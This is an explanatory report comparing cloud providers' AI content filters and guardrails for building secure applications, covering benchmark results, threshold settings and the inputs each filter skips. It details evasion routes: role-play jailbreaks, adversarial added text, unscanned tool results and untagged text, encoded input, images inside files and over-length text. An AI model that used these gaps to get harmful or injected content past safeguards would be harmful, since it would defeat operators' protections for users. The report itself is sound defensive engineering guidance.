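The model did better on depictions of violence than on threats or dangerous advice. Part of the difference may come from the test rather than the model. Threatening harassment is a subcategory of harassment, so it has fewer examples, and guessing would score lower on a rarer category. Still, a model that reliably recognises a battle scene may not recognise instructions for an attack.

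Classifiers can also learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of hate. OpenAI addressed this by generating sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filling the blank with a demographic group or an object, such as a black blanket. It used the sentences about groups as hateful examples and those about objects as safe ones. Adding 69,000 generated examples raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says the method reduced the bias "to some degree" but warns that its models may still have it.

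Classifiers also perform unevenly across languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four harm categories in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many other languages, but that detection and false alarms may vary. OpenAI reports better accuracy than its previous model across forty languages. Neither company's document gives error rates by language, so a ferry company with Greek and Turkish passengers would have to measure them itself.

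### GuardSet-X

In June 2025, Kang, Chen and colleagues published *GUARDSET-X*, an outside benchmark for comparing filters. They wanted to test filters against organisations' actual rules instead of a list of harms invented for the test, so they collected more than 150 policy documents, including social media rules, employers' codes of conduct, financial regulations and the EU's AI Act. They extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents, in more than 400 risk categories.

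Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule. For the harmless half of the test, a model changed each text as little as possible while reversing its purpose. For instance, an advertisement for a pyramid scheme might become a warning about one. This makes the test hard, because a filter can't succeed by reacting to the subject alone. But language models wrote both halves, so some labels may be wrong. The test has over 100,000 examples from eight fields.

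Kang and colleagues tested 19 filters, four of which are hosts' own products: two generations of OpenAI's moderation model, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Most of the others are openly released models such as Meta's Llama Guard. The table gives the hosted filters' detection rates in five areas.

| Area | OpenAI, older model | OpenAI, newer model | Microsoft | Amazon |
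|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online communities | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.7% | 49.9% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 53.0% |
| Law | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 33.1% |
| Code generation | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 37.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.4% | 46.9% | 1.8% | 79.7% |

These very low rates include texts about harms that Microsoft's filter wasn't built to catch, so they don't show that it misses almost everything within its scope. None of its four categories covers insider trading or phishing, so ignoring most of the examples about them was correct by the filter's own definitions. AWS's misconduct category covers crime and fraud, which probably explains much of Amazon's lead. OpenAI's categories for illicit advice probably account for the newer model's gain in cybersecurity.

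Scope doesn't explain all of the misses. All four products' definitions include hate and harassment, and so do the rules for online communities, yet Microsoft's filter found only about one in nine of the harmful texts in that category. Some of those rules cover other matters, such as impersonation, and the result also depends on the threshold. Several openly released filters did much better on the same texts. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, detected 88.3%, and IBM's smaller Granite Guardian model detected 86.7%.

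The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It is a poor guide to which filter a company should buy. Half the examples are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.67, which is higher than Amazon's filter scored in any area except cybersecurity.

Even within one field, some rules are much easier to enforce than others. On Instagram's rules, the 19 filters had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. An update can also make a filter worse in some categories. Llama Guard's average score on those rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its hate speech score fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. This is a reason to retest a hosted filter in each category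 after its host updates it.

Kang and colleagues also tried to mislead five of the strongest filters by adding text to harmful examples and refining it based on each filter's responses. They used only examples that all five filters had flagged without the added text. The share of altered examples that got through was 19.8% for WildGuard, 64.5% for a filter based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 67.7% for Nvidia's Aegis Defensive, 77.6% for MD-Judge 2 and 92.8% for the larger Granite Guardian model.

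This second test included none of the four hosted products, so it gives no failure rate for them. It does show that accuracy on ordinary text is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. The larger Granite Guardian had the best F1 score of all 19 filters on code generation, but adversarial wording got 99% of the harmful code examples past it. On rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, attacks involving prohibited practices succeeded less often than attacks involving less strictly regulated ones, perhaps because the most severe harms are easier to recognise.

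### The laboratories' own misuse classifiers

General harm categories don't suit some of the requests that worry model developers most. A question about growing a microbe or exploiting a flaw in a program can be calmly worded, and a vaccine researcher or a company's security tester might have good reason to ask it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run narrower classifiers on their own services, in areas they choose.

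OpenAI set out plans for stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached what it calls High capability. It has treated models as having High capability in cybersecurity since February 2026. OpenAI says it trains the model to refuse some requests, uses classifiers to check for others, and looks for abuse afterwards to disrupt it. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal computations as well as its text for signs of misuse. That could help with disguised requests, since the model has to process a request's meaning to answer it.

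GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the tightest limits. It is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown vulnerabilities in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but that OpenAI blocks it from creating exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

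Both companies' classifiers can stop a response. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and according to Android Central, trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak program will eventually get access to more complex work. Exempting some users makes sense in cybersecurity because a security tester and a thief may need the same exploit. No classifier can tell them apart from the request alone, so OpenAI has to decide whom to trust. Legitimate testers outside the program face the same blocks as everyone else.

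For violent requests outside these special areas, OpenAI also relies on the model's own refusals. OpenAI says Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when a user asks an agent to help plan a violent attack. It reports a similar improvement in severe cases where only the wider context reveals the danger, and says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. OpenAI made this comparison of its own models, but it concerns the kind of request that written harm categories handle worst, such as a question about brakes from a man who has spent ten messages complaining about his neighbour.

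## What the threshold settings mean

A threshold can apply to severity or to confidence, and the two can rank the same texts in opposite orders. For example, one ferry passenger complains that a man shoved her in the boarding queue, which is clearly violence, but mild. Another writes that if the company loses his bags again, the boat won't reach the harbour. He may be threatening to sink it, or he may be joking. A filter that measures confidence should score the first message higher, while one that measures severity should score the second higher if it classifies it as a threat.

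The difference matters most when a customer loosens the filter. At its loosest setting, a confidence filter may block the complaint about the shove and let the possible threat through. A severity filter would do the reverse, but only if it classified the man's remark as a real threat rather than a joke. Its severity grade doesn't show how close that decision was.

The Gemini API blocks text based on its probability of being unsafe, regardless of severity. Google gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The filter may give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might find the second worse. The API could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

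### Which quantity each service uses

Microsoft's thresholds apply to severity, and its jailbreak check, which returns only yes or no, has no threshold. The thresholds in AWS's guardrails and Google Cloud's Model Armor apply to confidence, for both harmful content and prompt attacks.

In June 2026, AWS added a different scale with an API that lets an application run individual checks at any step without first creating a guardrail. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes the results as "numeric severity and confidence scores". According to AWS's *Score definitions*, part of the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, the harm and prompt-attack checks return a severity score, while the check for personal data returns a confidence score.

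AWS defines this severity score as how strongly the content matches the check's criteria, not how certain the model is. This differs somewhat from the ordinary meaning of severity. A threat to break someone's finger and a threat to kill him both match AWS's definition of violence, so the death threat might not score higher. The score takes only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.65 has the same effect as one of 0.75. The new checks give developers some added control over prompt-attack filtering by scoring jailbreaks, injections and leakage separately.

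Google Cloud's version of the Gemini filters can use both probability and severity. According to Google Cloud, the "SEVERITY" method blocks a response if either score reaches the threshold, while the "PROBABILITY" method ignores severity. At the same threshold, the SEVERITY method is therefore at least as strict, but it can block responses that the filter rates as very unlikely to be harmful. One of Google Cloud's sample responses scores 0.11 for the probability of hate speech, which counts as negligible, and 0.28 for severity, which counts as low. By the published rule, the SEVERITY method at its strictest threshold would block this response as hate speech.

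Google Cloud's documents give different default methods. The guide to the filters lists severity, but *SafetySetting* lists probability. The *SafetySetting* page refers readers to newer documentation, so the guide is probably right. The web console uses only probability, so a developer who tunes a threshold there may find that the same threshold blocks more in the API.

Labels such as "medium" also cover different scores. In another of Google Cloud's samples, a developer tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocks the answer as harassment at its strictest threshold. The answer scores 0.72 for probability and 0.31 for severity, and both count as medium. Google Cloud defines harassment as comments targeting an individual, and the universe isn't one, so this looks like a false alarm.

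The table lists the settings. Microsoft's and AWS's are as of mid-2026, and Google's and OpenAI's are as of October 2026.

| Service | What the threshold applies to | Settings, from least to most blocking | Effect of "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, harm categories | Severity | High, Medium, Low | Blocks least |
| Microsoft, jailbreaks | Nothing; the check gives a yes or no | No levels | None |
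| AWS guardrails | Confidence | None, Low, Medium, High | Blocks most |
| AWS's newer checks | Strength of match, which AWS calls severity | The customer's own cut-off; lower numbers block more | None |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Confidence | High, Medium and above, Low and above | Blocks least |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Probability, or probability and severity | Off, only high, medium and above, low and above | Blocks least, apart from Off |
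| Gemini API | Probability | Off, Block few, Block some, Block most | Blocks least, apart from Off |
| OpenAI moderation | Confidence | The customer's own cut-off; lower numbers block more | None |

The High setting blocks the most content in AWS's Bedrock and the least in Google's Model Armor. In Bedrock it sets the filter's strength, while in Model Armor it sets the minimum confidence level at which the filter acts. A company that moves from Bedrock to Model Armor and copies its settings by name would turn its strictest filters into its loosest ones, and would get no error message.

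### One sentence at three strengths

In an AWS example, the filters classify a statement as hate with HIGH confidence, insults with LOW, sexual content with NONE and violence with MEDIUM. AWS doesn't print the statement, but readers can work out from the four labels what each setting would do.

According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to Low strength blocks only content rated harmful with HIGH confidence, Medium blocks HIGH and MEDIUM, and High blocks everything except NONE. Suppose a statement is rated HIGH for hate, MEDIUM for violence, LOW for insults and NONE for sexual content. With every filter set to Low, only the hate filter blocks it. At Medium, the violence filter blocks it too, and at High, so does the insults filter. The sexual content filter doesn't block it at any setting.

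The user sees no difference between these three cases, because one filter is enough to block the whole statement. The difference appears when the customer turns a filter off. Suppose a museum's chatbot discusses wartime propaganda, and the museum turns off the hate filter because it blocks too many quotations. The statement now passes if the violence filter is at Low and the insults filter isn't at High. If the violence filter is at Medium, it still blocks the statement, and the museum may wonder why turning off the hate filter didn't help.

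The MEDIUM label for violence indicates moderate confidence that the statement is violent. It doesn't measure severity, so the statement could threaten a slap or a massacre. No combination of strengths lets the museum allow mild violence while blocking severe violence. Microsoft's severity grades are meant for that purpose.

AWS lets customers set different filter strengths for prompts and responses. The ferry company might use Low for messages from passengers, who are sometimes angry, and High for its chatbot's replies, where angry language is unnecessary. The same sentence could then pass in a complaint and be blocked in a reply.

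### Defaults and changes that need approval

Microsoft's default threshold is Medium for all four harm categories. Most violent scenes in fiction therefore pass, and so does the request for advice after a friend's suicide, but a neutral reference to a known mass shooting may be blocked.

*AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from the cloud-management software company Turbot, reports that AWS's console starts new guardrails at Medium strength for the five harm categories and High for prompt attacks. Because this is a third party's account, customers should check the values in their own console.

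The Gemini filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, including a jailbreak filter that Google now lists among the Gemini API's adjustable categories. Google Cloud's guide contradicts itself by labeling "medium and above" as the default in its instructions for raw web requests. A developer who wants filtering should set the threshold explicitly.

Microsoft restricts how far customers can loosen its filters, though its statements about this are hard to reconcile. Its documentation says that all the safety policies are configurable. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the default filters sometimes blocked customers' phone numbers. A Microsoft moderator replied that Rehman could create a custom filter with different severity levels, but that the default filter would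 still apply underneath for most customers. Customers who want more relaxed filtering, or filtering that only labels content, must apply to Microsoft for "modified content filtering". The moderator didn't say whether raising the threshold from Medium to High counts as more relaxed, or why a harm filter would block a phone number.

Google Cloud's restriction is stranger. Any customer can leave the Gemini filters off, in which case they return no scores. The "BLOCK_NONE" setting returns scores without blocking anything, but it isn't available to all users on generally available models, so a customer may need permission to use it.

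### Running a filter without blocking

Detect-only modes let a customer see what a filter would block before turning on blocking. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "Detect" option that takes no action but records each finding in a trace, a log of the checks returned with the service's response. In AWS's example, a violence filter at High strength detects violence with LOW confidence and takes no action. If the customer doesn't want to block such text, AWS suggests lowering the strength and repeating the test.

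A repeat may not be necessary, because the trace includes the confidence level. Suppose the ferry company runs its violence filter at High strength in detect mode for a month, and the filter flags 40 messages with HIGH confidence, 60 with MEDIUM and 200 with LOW. Low strength would have blocked 40 messages, Medium 100 and High all 300. Staff can read the 200 LOW-confidence messages and decide whether blocking them would have been worth it.

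Google Cloud offers a similar choice for Model Armor between "Inspect only" and "Inspect and block", and recommends starting with "Inspect only". That setting blocks nothing and writes its findings to Google's logging service, so a customer who hasn't enabled logging won't see them. AWS's newer checks always leave the application to decide whether to block the content, redact it or show a warning, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*.

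Detect-only modes are better at revealing false alarms than misses. The ferry company can read 300 flagged messages, but any attack the filter missed is among the thousands it didn't flag. To measure misses, the company has to test the filter on examples it already knows are harmful, as Google Cloud also recommends.

### Google's advice on where to start

Google Cloud advises Model Armor customers to start with High or "Medium and above" for both harmful content and prompt attacks. Its sample plan sets hate speech and harassment to High and prompt attacks to Medium. Google recommends moving to High if customers still get many false alarms. If they find too little protection in one category, it recommends lowering the threshold for that category only, after thorough testing.

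Following this advice leads to more misses but fewer interruptions. At High, Model Armor flags only content that it rates as almost certainly a violation. If it rated the message from the passenger with the lost bags as a threat with medium confidence, the message would pass. That is probably the right trade for a help desk, since most people who say such things about lost luggage don't act on them. It is a worse trade for an agent that can send money, because a single missed attack could do more harm than many false alarms.

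Google Cloud says "Low and above" may suit prompt-attack detection where a miss would be critical, but recommends against it for general harm categories. It describes the risk of false alarms at the three levels as very low, moderate and high but gives no figures, so customers have to rely on outside tests or their own to measure the rates.

If Turbot is right about AWS's console, AWS starts prompt-attack detection at the level that Google Cloud tells customers to use with caution. The two companies may not disagree as much as this suggests, because LOW confidence may not mean the same probability at AWS as it does at Google.

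### Minimum settings for a whole organisation

A large company may have dozens of teams building chatbots, and some will loosen a filter that annoys them. Google Cloud and AWS both let administrators set a minimum level of protection, but they resolve conflicts differently.

An administrator can apply Model Armor's minimums, called floor settings, to an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, the setting lower in the hierarchy wins if two conflict, so a project's floor overrides its folder's floor. A project with unusual needs can therefore have its own rules, but anyone who can edit its floor settings can also weaken the organisation's minimum for that project. Google Cloud says that floor settings apply to new and modified templates, which suggests that an old template can stay below the minimum until someone edits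 it.

When more than one guardrail covers a request on AWS, the strictest setting applies. AWS made organisation-wide guardrails generally available in April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written in January while the feature was still in preview, explains that a request can be subject to the organisation's, the account's and the application's guardrails at once. If head office sets violence to Medium, then Medium applies when the ferry team chooses Low, and High applies when the team chooses High.

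Enforcement can also make calls fail. The January document warns that calls to models that don't support guardrails will return an error. These include embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. If the ferry chatbot uses one on Bedrock to find the baggage rules, a new guardrail from head office could stop it from finding them.

Teams may also be able to avoid an enforced guardrail by tagging only part of the user's text for checking. AWS tells administrators to prevent this by setting the guardrail to "ignore" such tags. But the sample policy beside that instruction sets it to "honor" them, so an administrator who copies the sample still lets teams limit what is checked.

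## Which text the filters scan

A filter can't catch attacks in text it never receives. If 40 of every 100 attacks arrive in web pages and the other 60 in users' messages, a filter that scans only the messages and detects 95% of the attacks in them catches 57 of the 100. All three large cloud hosts document such gaps. Customers can close some of them by changing a setting or adding a few lines of code, but not others.

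### Marked and unmarked text

Bedrock's InvokeModel interface lets developers send the system prompt, search results and user's question as a single block of text, while its Converse interface takes a list of separate messages.

On InvokeModel, the prompt-attack filter scans only text that the developer has put between special tags. AWS warned in June 2026 that the filter scans nothing if the prompt has no tags. The harm filters scan the whole prompt if it has no tags, but only the tagged parts if it has some, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* (European Sovereign Cloud documentation, July 2026). A developer who tags only the passenger's question to switch on prompt-attack detection therefore also stops the harm filters from scanning the search results.

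Converse has a similar marker called guardContent. *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, from AWS's November 2026 documentation, describes what changes when a developer uses it. The table combines the rules for both interfaces.

| Interface and marking | What the harm filters read | What the prompt-attack filter reads |
|---|---|---|
| InvokeModel, no tags | The whole prompt | Nothing |
| InvokeModel, only the question tagged | The question | The question |
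| Converse, nothing marked | Text in all messages, but not the system prompt | Text in all messages, but not the system prompt |
| Converse, only the question marked | The question | The question |

The Converse documentation states that a guardrail skips all unmarked text once any text is marked, but it also gives an example in which a filter for banned words still scans the unmarked text. It is safer for developers to assume that no filter scans unmarked text in this case.

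AWS lets customers leave text out because a short question takes less time and money to check than a long prompt. It also reasons that the developer wrote the system prompt and that search results may come from trusted sources, such as the ferry company's own baggage rules. Pages from the open web don't have that assurance, so a developer whose application searches it should tag those pages too. One prompt can contain several tagged passages. AWS also recommends a new random tag name for every request, because a user who can predict the tag can try to place text outside it.

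Developers can check their marking in the guardrail's trace, which shows how much text the guardrail read. In one of AWS's samples, the user's message contains a marked request for heavy metal songs and an unmarked instruction to answer only with a list. The trace shows that the guardrail read 39 of the message's 72 characters, and the other 33 match the length of the instruction.

Microsoft's filters also depend on how the developer labels text. In the Chat Completions API, they scan the latest user message for the four harm categories, according to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation for its classic portal. Prompt Shields checks for document attacks only if the developer puts each web page or email between document markers and escapes its special characters so that the safety system can parse it. The developer also has to turn the check on, because Microsoft's default policies for text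 models didn't include it as of June 2026.

### Tool calls and tool results

Suppose the ferry company turns its chatbot into an agent that can read the company's mail, and a supplier's email reaches the model as a tool result. As of November 2026, a guardrail attached to a Converse call doesn't evaluate tool results, the developer's tool descriptions or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool. This is true of every type of filter, so setting the prompt-attack filter to High makes no difference. The guardrail would evaluate the same email if the developer pasted it into an ordinary message.

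AWS explains that its guardrails protect the "model boundary" and that tools operate outside it. This is only partly convincing, because a tool result becomes part of the model's next prompt. Delay may be a better reason for not scanning tool calls and results. In AWS's sample trace, the guardrail takes 240 milliseconds to process one short message. At that speed, an agent that makes 20 tool calls and checks each one before and after would spend almost ten seconds on filtering.

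Customers can close the gap with ApplyGuardrail, a separate interface that checks any text the application submits. AWS has published sample code that calls it at three points: before the agent starts on a request, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns a result. If the last check finds a problem, the code replaces the tool's result with a block message, so the agent never reads the original.

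The sample needs some changes before a company relies on it to catch hidden instructions. It submits tool results as "output", so the guardrail applies its output policies to them, but AWS's instructions for setting up the prompt-attack filter through its API provide a strength only for input. The code may therefore catch violent language in a web page but miss an instruction to forward the user's files. Submitting tool results as input should fix this. The sample also checks only plain-text arguments, so it doesn't examine a list of recipients that the agent passes to a mail tool.

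The API for individual checks that AWS added in June 2026 gives developers another way to examine each step. A guardrail can also sit in a gateway that the agent's requests pass through. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) describes blocking requests this way in AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. Google Cloud made a similar arrangement for Model Armor generally available in June 2026, according to its *Model Armor release notes*. A gateway saves each team from writing its own checks, but it can't examine traffic that takes another route.

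Microsoft lets customers choose the scan points for each control. Prompt Shields can look for document attacks in user input and in tool responses, but if a customer selects only user input, it will miss instructions in an email that the agent fetches. When attacks are missed, Microsoft advises checking that the scan points match where the attacks occur. As of June 2026, the two tool scan points worked only for agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, and Spotlighting didn't work for any agents.

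An agent's guardrail also completely replaces that of its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model and the agent each have a violence control that scans inputs and outputs, but the agent's control doesn't cover tools, so its tool calls and tool results aren't checked for violence. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's. If the inherited guardrail is Microsoft's default, then going by the published list, no filter scans the agent's tool results for hidden instructions. Microsoft's guided set-up reduces the risk of such an oversight by choosing controls and scan points based on the customer's answers about the agent's users, data and tools.

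### Conversations that become harmful gradually

A harmful purpose may be clear only from several messages together. Suppose the man who complains about his neighbour asks when people on a quiet street usually leave for work and, several messages later, how a car's brakes can fail. Someone who read the whole conversation would be worried, but a filter that scans one message at a time would probably block none of them. Checking the model's replies may not help either, because an explanation of brake failure is ordinary mechanical advice.

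As of October 2026, Model Armor scans one message at a time, which Google Cloud presents as a privacy protection. Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it after the analysis, unless the customer turns on logging. Privacy is a reason not to store earlier messages, but it doesn't explain why the filter can't receive them again. The application usually sends the conversation to the model with every new message, and could send the same text to the filter.

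Cost is a stronger reason, because Google charges for Model Armor by the token. If a conversation has 20 user messages of 200 tokens each, checking each message once takes 4,000 tokens. Checking all the user's messages so far at every turn takes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 42,000 tokens. Checking only the latest five messages together at every turn is a compromise that takes 18,000. But a user can spread a request over more than five messages, and it is unclear how well a filter built for single prompts would judge several joined together.

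Joining messages can also make the filter block harmless ones. If an angry passenger writes one message that the filter flags, the next four checks will include the same words, and the filter may block his polite apology too. An application can avoid this by removing a blocked message from the history, or by using the joint check only to alert staff.

The other hosts don't clearly solve the problem. On Converse, AWS's guardrail reads all the messages if the developer marks none, but AWS doesn't specify whether it judges them together or one by one. AWS also suggests leaving out the history to save money, because the guardrail may have already checked it. That works for an insult, which is equally insulting whenever it is checked, but not for the man with the neighbour, whose earlier messages became suspicious only when he asked about brakes. Microsoft documents that its filter checks the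 latest user message, so it has the same problem.

### Long texts

Model Armor's length limits have changed since last year, so older figures are out of date. In May 2025, its filters accepted up to 2,000 tokens. Google raised the prompt-attack filter's limit to 10,000 tokens in July 2025, then in August 2026 raised the limit to 65,536 tokens (about 262,000 characters) for prompt attacks, harmful content and child sexual abuse material. The filter for personal and other sensitive data accepts about 130,000 tokens of English. Model Armor skips files and images larger than 4 MB.

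When a text exceeds a Model Armor filter's token limit, the filter still reports a match if it finds a violation. If it finds none, it returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND", as Google Cloud explains. An application that blocks only matches will therefore let the text through, although the filter hasn't cleared it. The application should reject the text or split it into shorter pieces. Another option is Google's real-time streaming mode, available since 2026, which has no token limit.

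Model Armor has a separate limit for links and checks only the first 256 web addresses in a prompt or response for malicious sites. Few chatbot answers contain that many, but an agent that reads a large spreadsheet of suppliers could exceed the limit.

Microsoft's standalone filtering service accepts much less text. An edition of Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* from about 2024 lists the Prompt Shields limits as 10,000 characters for the prompt and up to five documents totalling another 10,000. The limit seems to have stayed in place, since TrueFoundry, whose software connects to Prompt Shields, listed 10,000 characters per request in August 2026. Microsoft says that text over the limit produces an error. This is safer than silently skipping the scan, as long as the application doesn't ignore the error and continue without the check.

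Microsoft advises customers to split longer texts for its harm classifier. Splitting can cut a hidden instruction into two parts that each look harmless, so the pieces should overlap. With an overlap of 1,000 characters, a 30,000-character staff handbook needs four checks instead of three.

### Encodings, images and languages

Model Armor doesn't decode text in Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or a cipher. Capable models can decode some of these, so a model may understand a request that the filter processes as meaningless characters. Google doesn't give a reason for the limit, but text can be encoded in countless ways, and trying to decode them all would make a filter slow. An application can decode the common formats before it calls the filter. A ferry company could also reject encoded messages, since passengers have no reason to send them, but a coding assistant can't because programmers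 handle encoded data every day.

Model Armor doesn't support audio or video, but customers who accept voice messages could transcribe them and send the filter the text. Model Armor extracts text from PDF, CSV, plain text, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. It doesn't screen images inside those files, so an instruction on a photographed page in a PDF could get past the filter and reach a model that can read images.

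Google added screening for separate images in June 2026, as a preview with several restrictions:

- The image must be a JPEG, PNG or BMP file.
- The standard methods for checking prompts and responses accept one image per request, and don't screen an image that comes with text.
- Image screening works only through Google's US and EU multi-region endpoints, and elsewhere the response reports a failure.

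The rule about text is the most awkward, because people usually send a picture with a question about it. The application can submit the two separately, but then neither check covers the combination. For example, a photograph of a house and the question "When is nobody home?" are more worrying together than separately.

The filters cover fewer languages than the models do. Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields in the same eight languages as its harm classifiers. Google reported in June 2025 that it had tested its prompt-attack and harm filters in those eight languages and Korean. Neither list includes Greek or Turkish, so the ferry company might translate passengers' messages in those languages into English before checking them. This adds delay, and the translation may soften a threat.

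Google's release notes indicate that Model Armor itself translates non-English text. Customers must enable its multi-language detection, and they can either specify the language or let the filter identify it. Since February 2026, the filter has relied on the language the customer specifies. If the ferry company labels every message as English, the filter will scan Greek messages as if they were English, so automatic detection is safer when users write in different languages.

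AWS's two tiers also support different languages, so customers should check the list for their tier. Only the Standard tier checks for harmful content in code. The Classic tier's filter isn't designed to catch, for example, an insult that a coding assistant writes in a code comment.

A filter that supports the customer's language may still be unavailable in the customer's region. In early September 2026, Model Armor customers in Seoul or Melbourne who required Google to process data locally could use only the filter for sensitive data. Melbourne gained the prompt-attack and harm filters later that month, but Google's notes up to 21 October list no such change for Seoul. Customers in Seoul can get the other filters if they let Google process text in another country, but their regulator may forbid this.

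### Streaming and reasoning

A service that streams replies can either check the text before anyone reads it or deliver it faster. In AWS's default mode, the guardrail checks one or more pieces of the reply before releasing them. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says this mode adds delay but is more accurate. In the asynchronous mode, the application receives text immediately while the guardrail checks it in the background.

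Microsoft offers the same choice. Its default mode holds text back and releases it in pieces after checking them, while its Asynchronous Filter doesn't hold text back. Developers can mistake the default mode's delay for a fault. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer whose GPT-4o replies kept stalling switched to asynchronous filtering and reported "lightning speed".

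If an application displays text while the filter is still checking it, the user may read harmful text before the application can delete it. An agent can't take back an email that it sent on the basis of unchecked text, so it should wait for the filter. The application could show a progress message in the meantime.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. As of July 2026, AWS's content filters don't scan this reasoning, and AWS doesn't explain why. The exclusion is harmless if the application discards the reasoning. But some applications show it to users, and a model could describe a dangerous procedure there before refusing to give it in the answer. A developer who wants to display reasoning can submit it to ApplyGuardrail before showing it, which adds another check and more delay.

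## Detection rates and false alarms in tests

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, one of the most detailed comparisons of cloud hosts' filters, identifies the hosts only as Platforms 1, 2 and 3 to avoid bias for or against any provider. Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and so has an interest in showing that built-in filters leave gaps. The team finished its tests before 10 March 2025.

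### Three unnamed platforms

Unit 42 used the same language model on all three platforms and set every filter for harmful content and prompt attacks to its strictest level. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. The harmless prompts included general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems, requests to review code and requests for images. Some used words such as "kill" and "drugs" innocently. The jailbreaks were single messages from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Unit 42 picked ones that human reviewers had previously judged successful.

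| Blocked by the input filter | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, of 123 | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (93%) |
| Harmless prompts, of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platforms 2 and 3 differed by only two jailbreaks, which could easily be chance. But Platform 3 blocked about 22 times as many harmless prompts as Platform 2.

Most of the jailbreaks that got through used role play, which gives the model a character or sets the request in a scene. Role play accounted for 42 of the 51 misses that Unit 42 classified on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. Nearly all the others were indirect requests that hinted at something harmful. Unit 42 suspects that the filters rely on keywords and explicit phrases. That is plausible, but if most of the 123 jailbreaks used role play, most of the misses would too, even if the filters caught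 role play as often as other methods.

The seven harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked were all requests to review code. Platform 3 blocked 25 code-review requests, along with 95 mathematics questions, six general-knowledge questions and five image requests. Its filter would therefore cause many more false alarms in a school's homework app than on a ferry company's help desk, which would get few mathematics questions.

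Unit 42 also turned off the input filters to test the output filters separately. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, or 89%, which is close to the share that the two better input filters blocked. Of the remaining 14 harmful answers, the output filters caught 9 on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3.

These figures suggest that the input filters and the model do not tend to fail on the same prompts, though the numbers are too small to rule this out. On Platform 1, the model answered harmfully in 5 of the 51 cases that the input filter missed. If the two failed independently, the expected number would be 14 × 51/123, or about 6. On Platforms 2 and 3, the expected number was about one each, and there were none. The input filters therefore added protection in this test.

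Some of Unit 42's counts conflict. On Platform 1, the filter blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreaks and missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for. If the filter blocked all seven, its detection rate was 59% instead of 53%. Two tables also give different counts of the harmful answers that the output filters blocked on the three platforms, with 2, 1 and 0 in one table and 9, 13 and 8 in the other. The smaller figures may count only answers to jailbreaks that had already passed the input filter. The larger figures are easier to trust because, together with the model's refusals and the harmful answers that got through, they add up to 123 on every platform.

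### A million requests

The effect of a 0.6% false alarm rate depends on how rare attacks are. If *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged requests that are real attacks is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies Unit 42's rates for the input filters to a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
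|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 528 | 911 | 927 |
| Attacks missed | 472 | 89 | 73 |
| False alarms | 999 | 5,994 | 130,869 |
| Share of flags that are real attacks | 35% | 13% | 0.7% |

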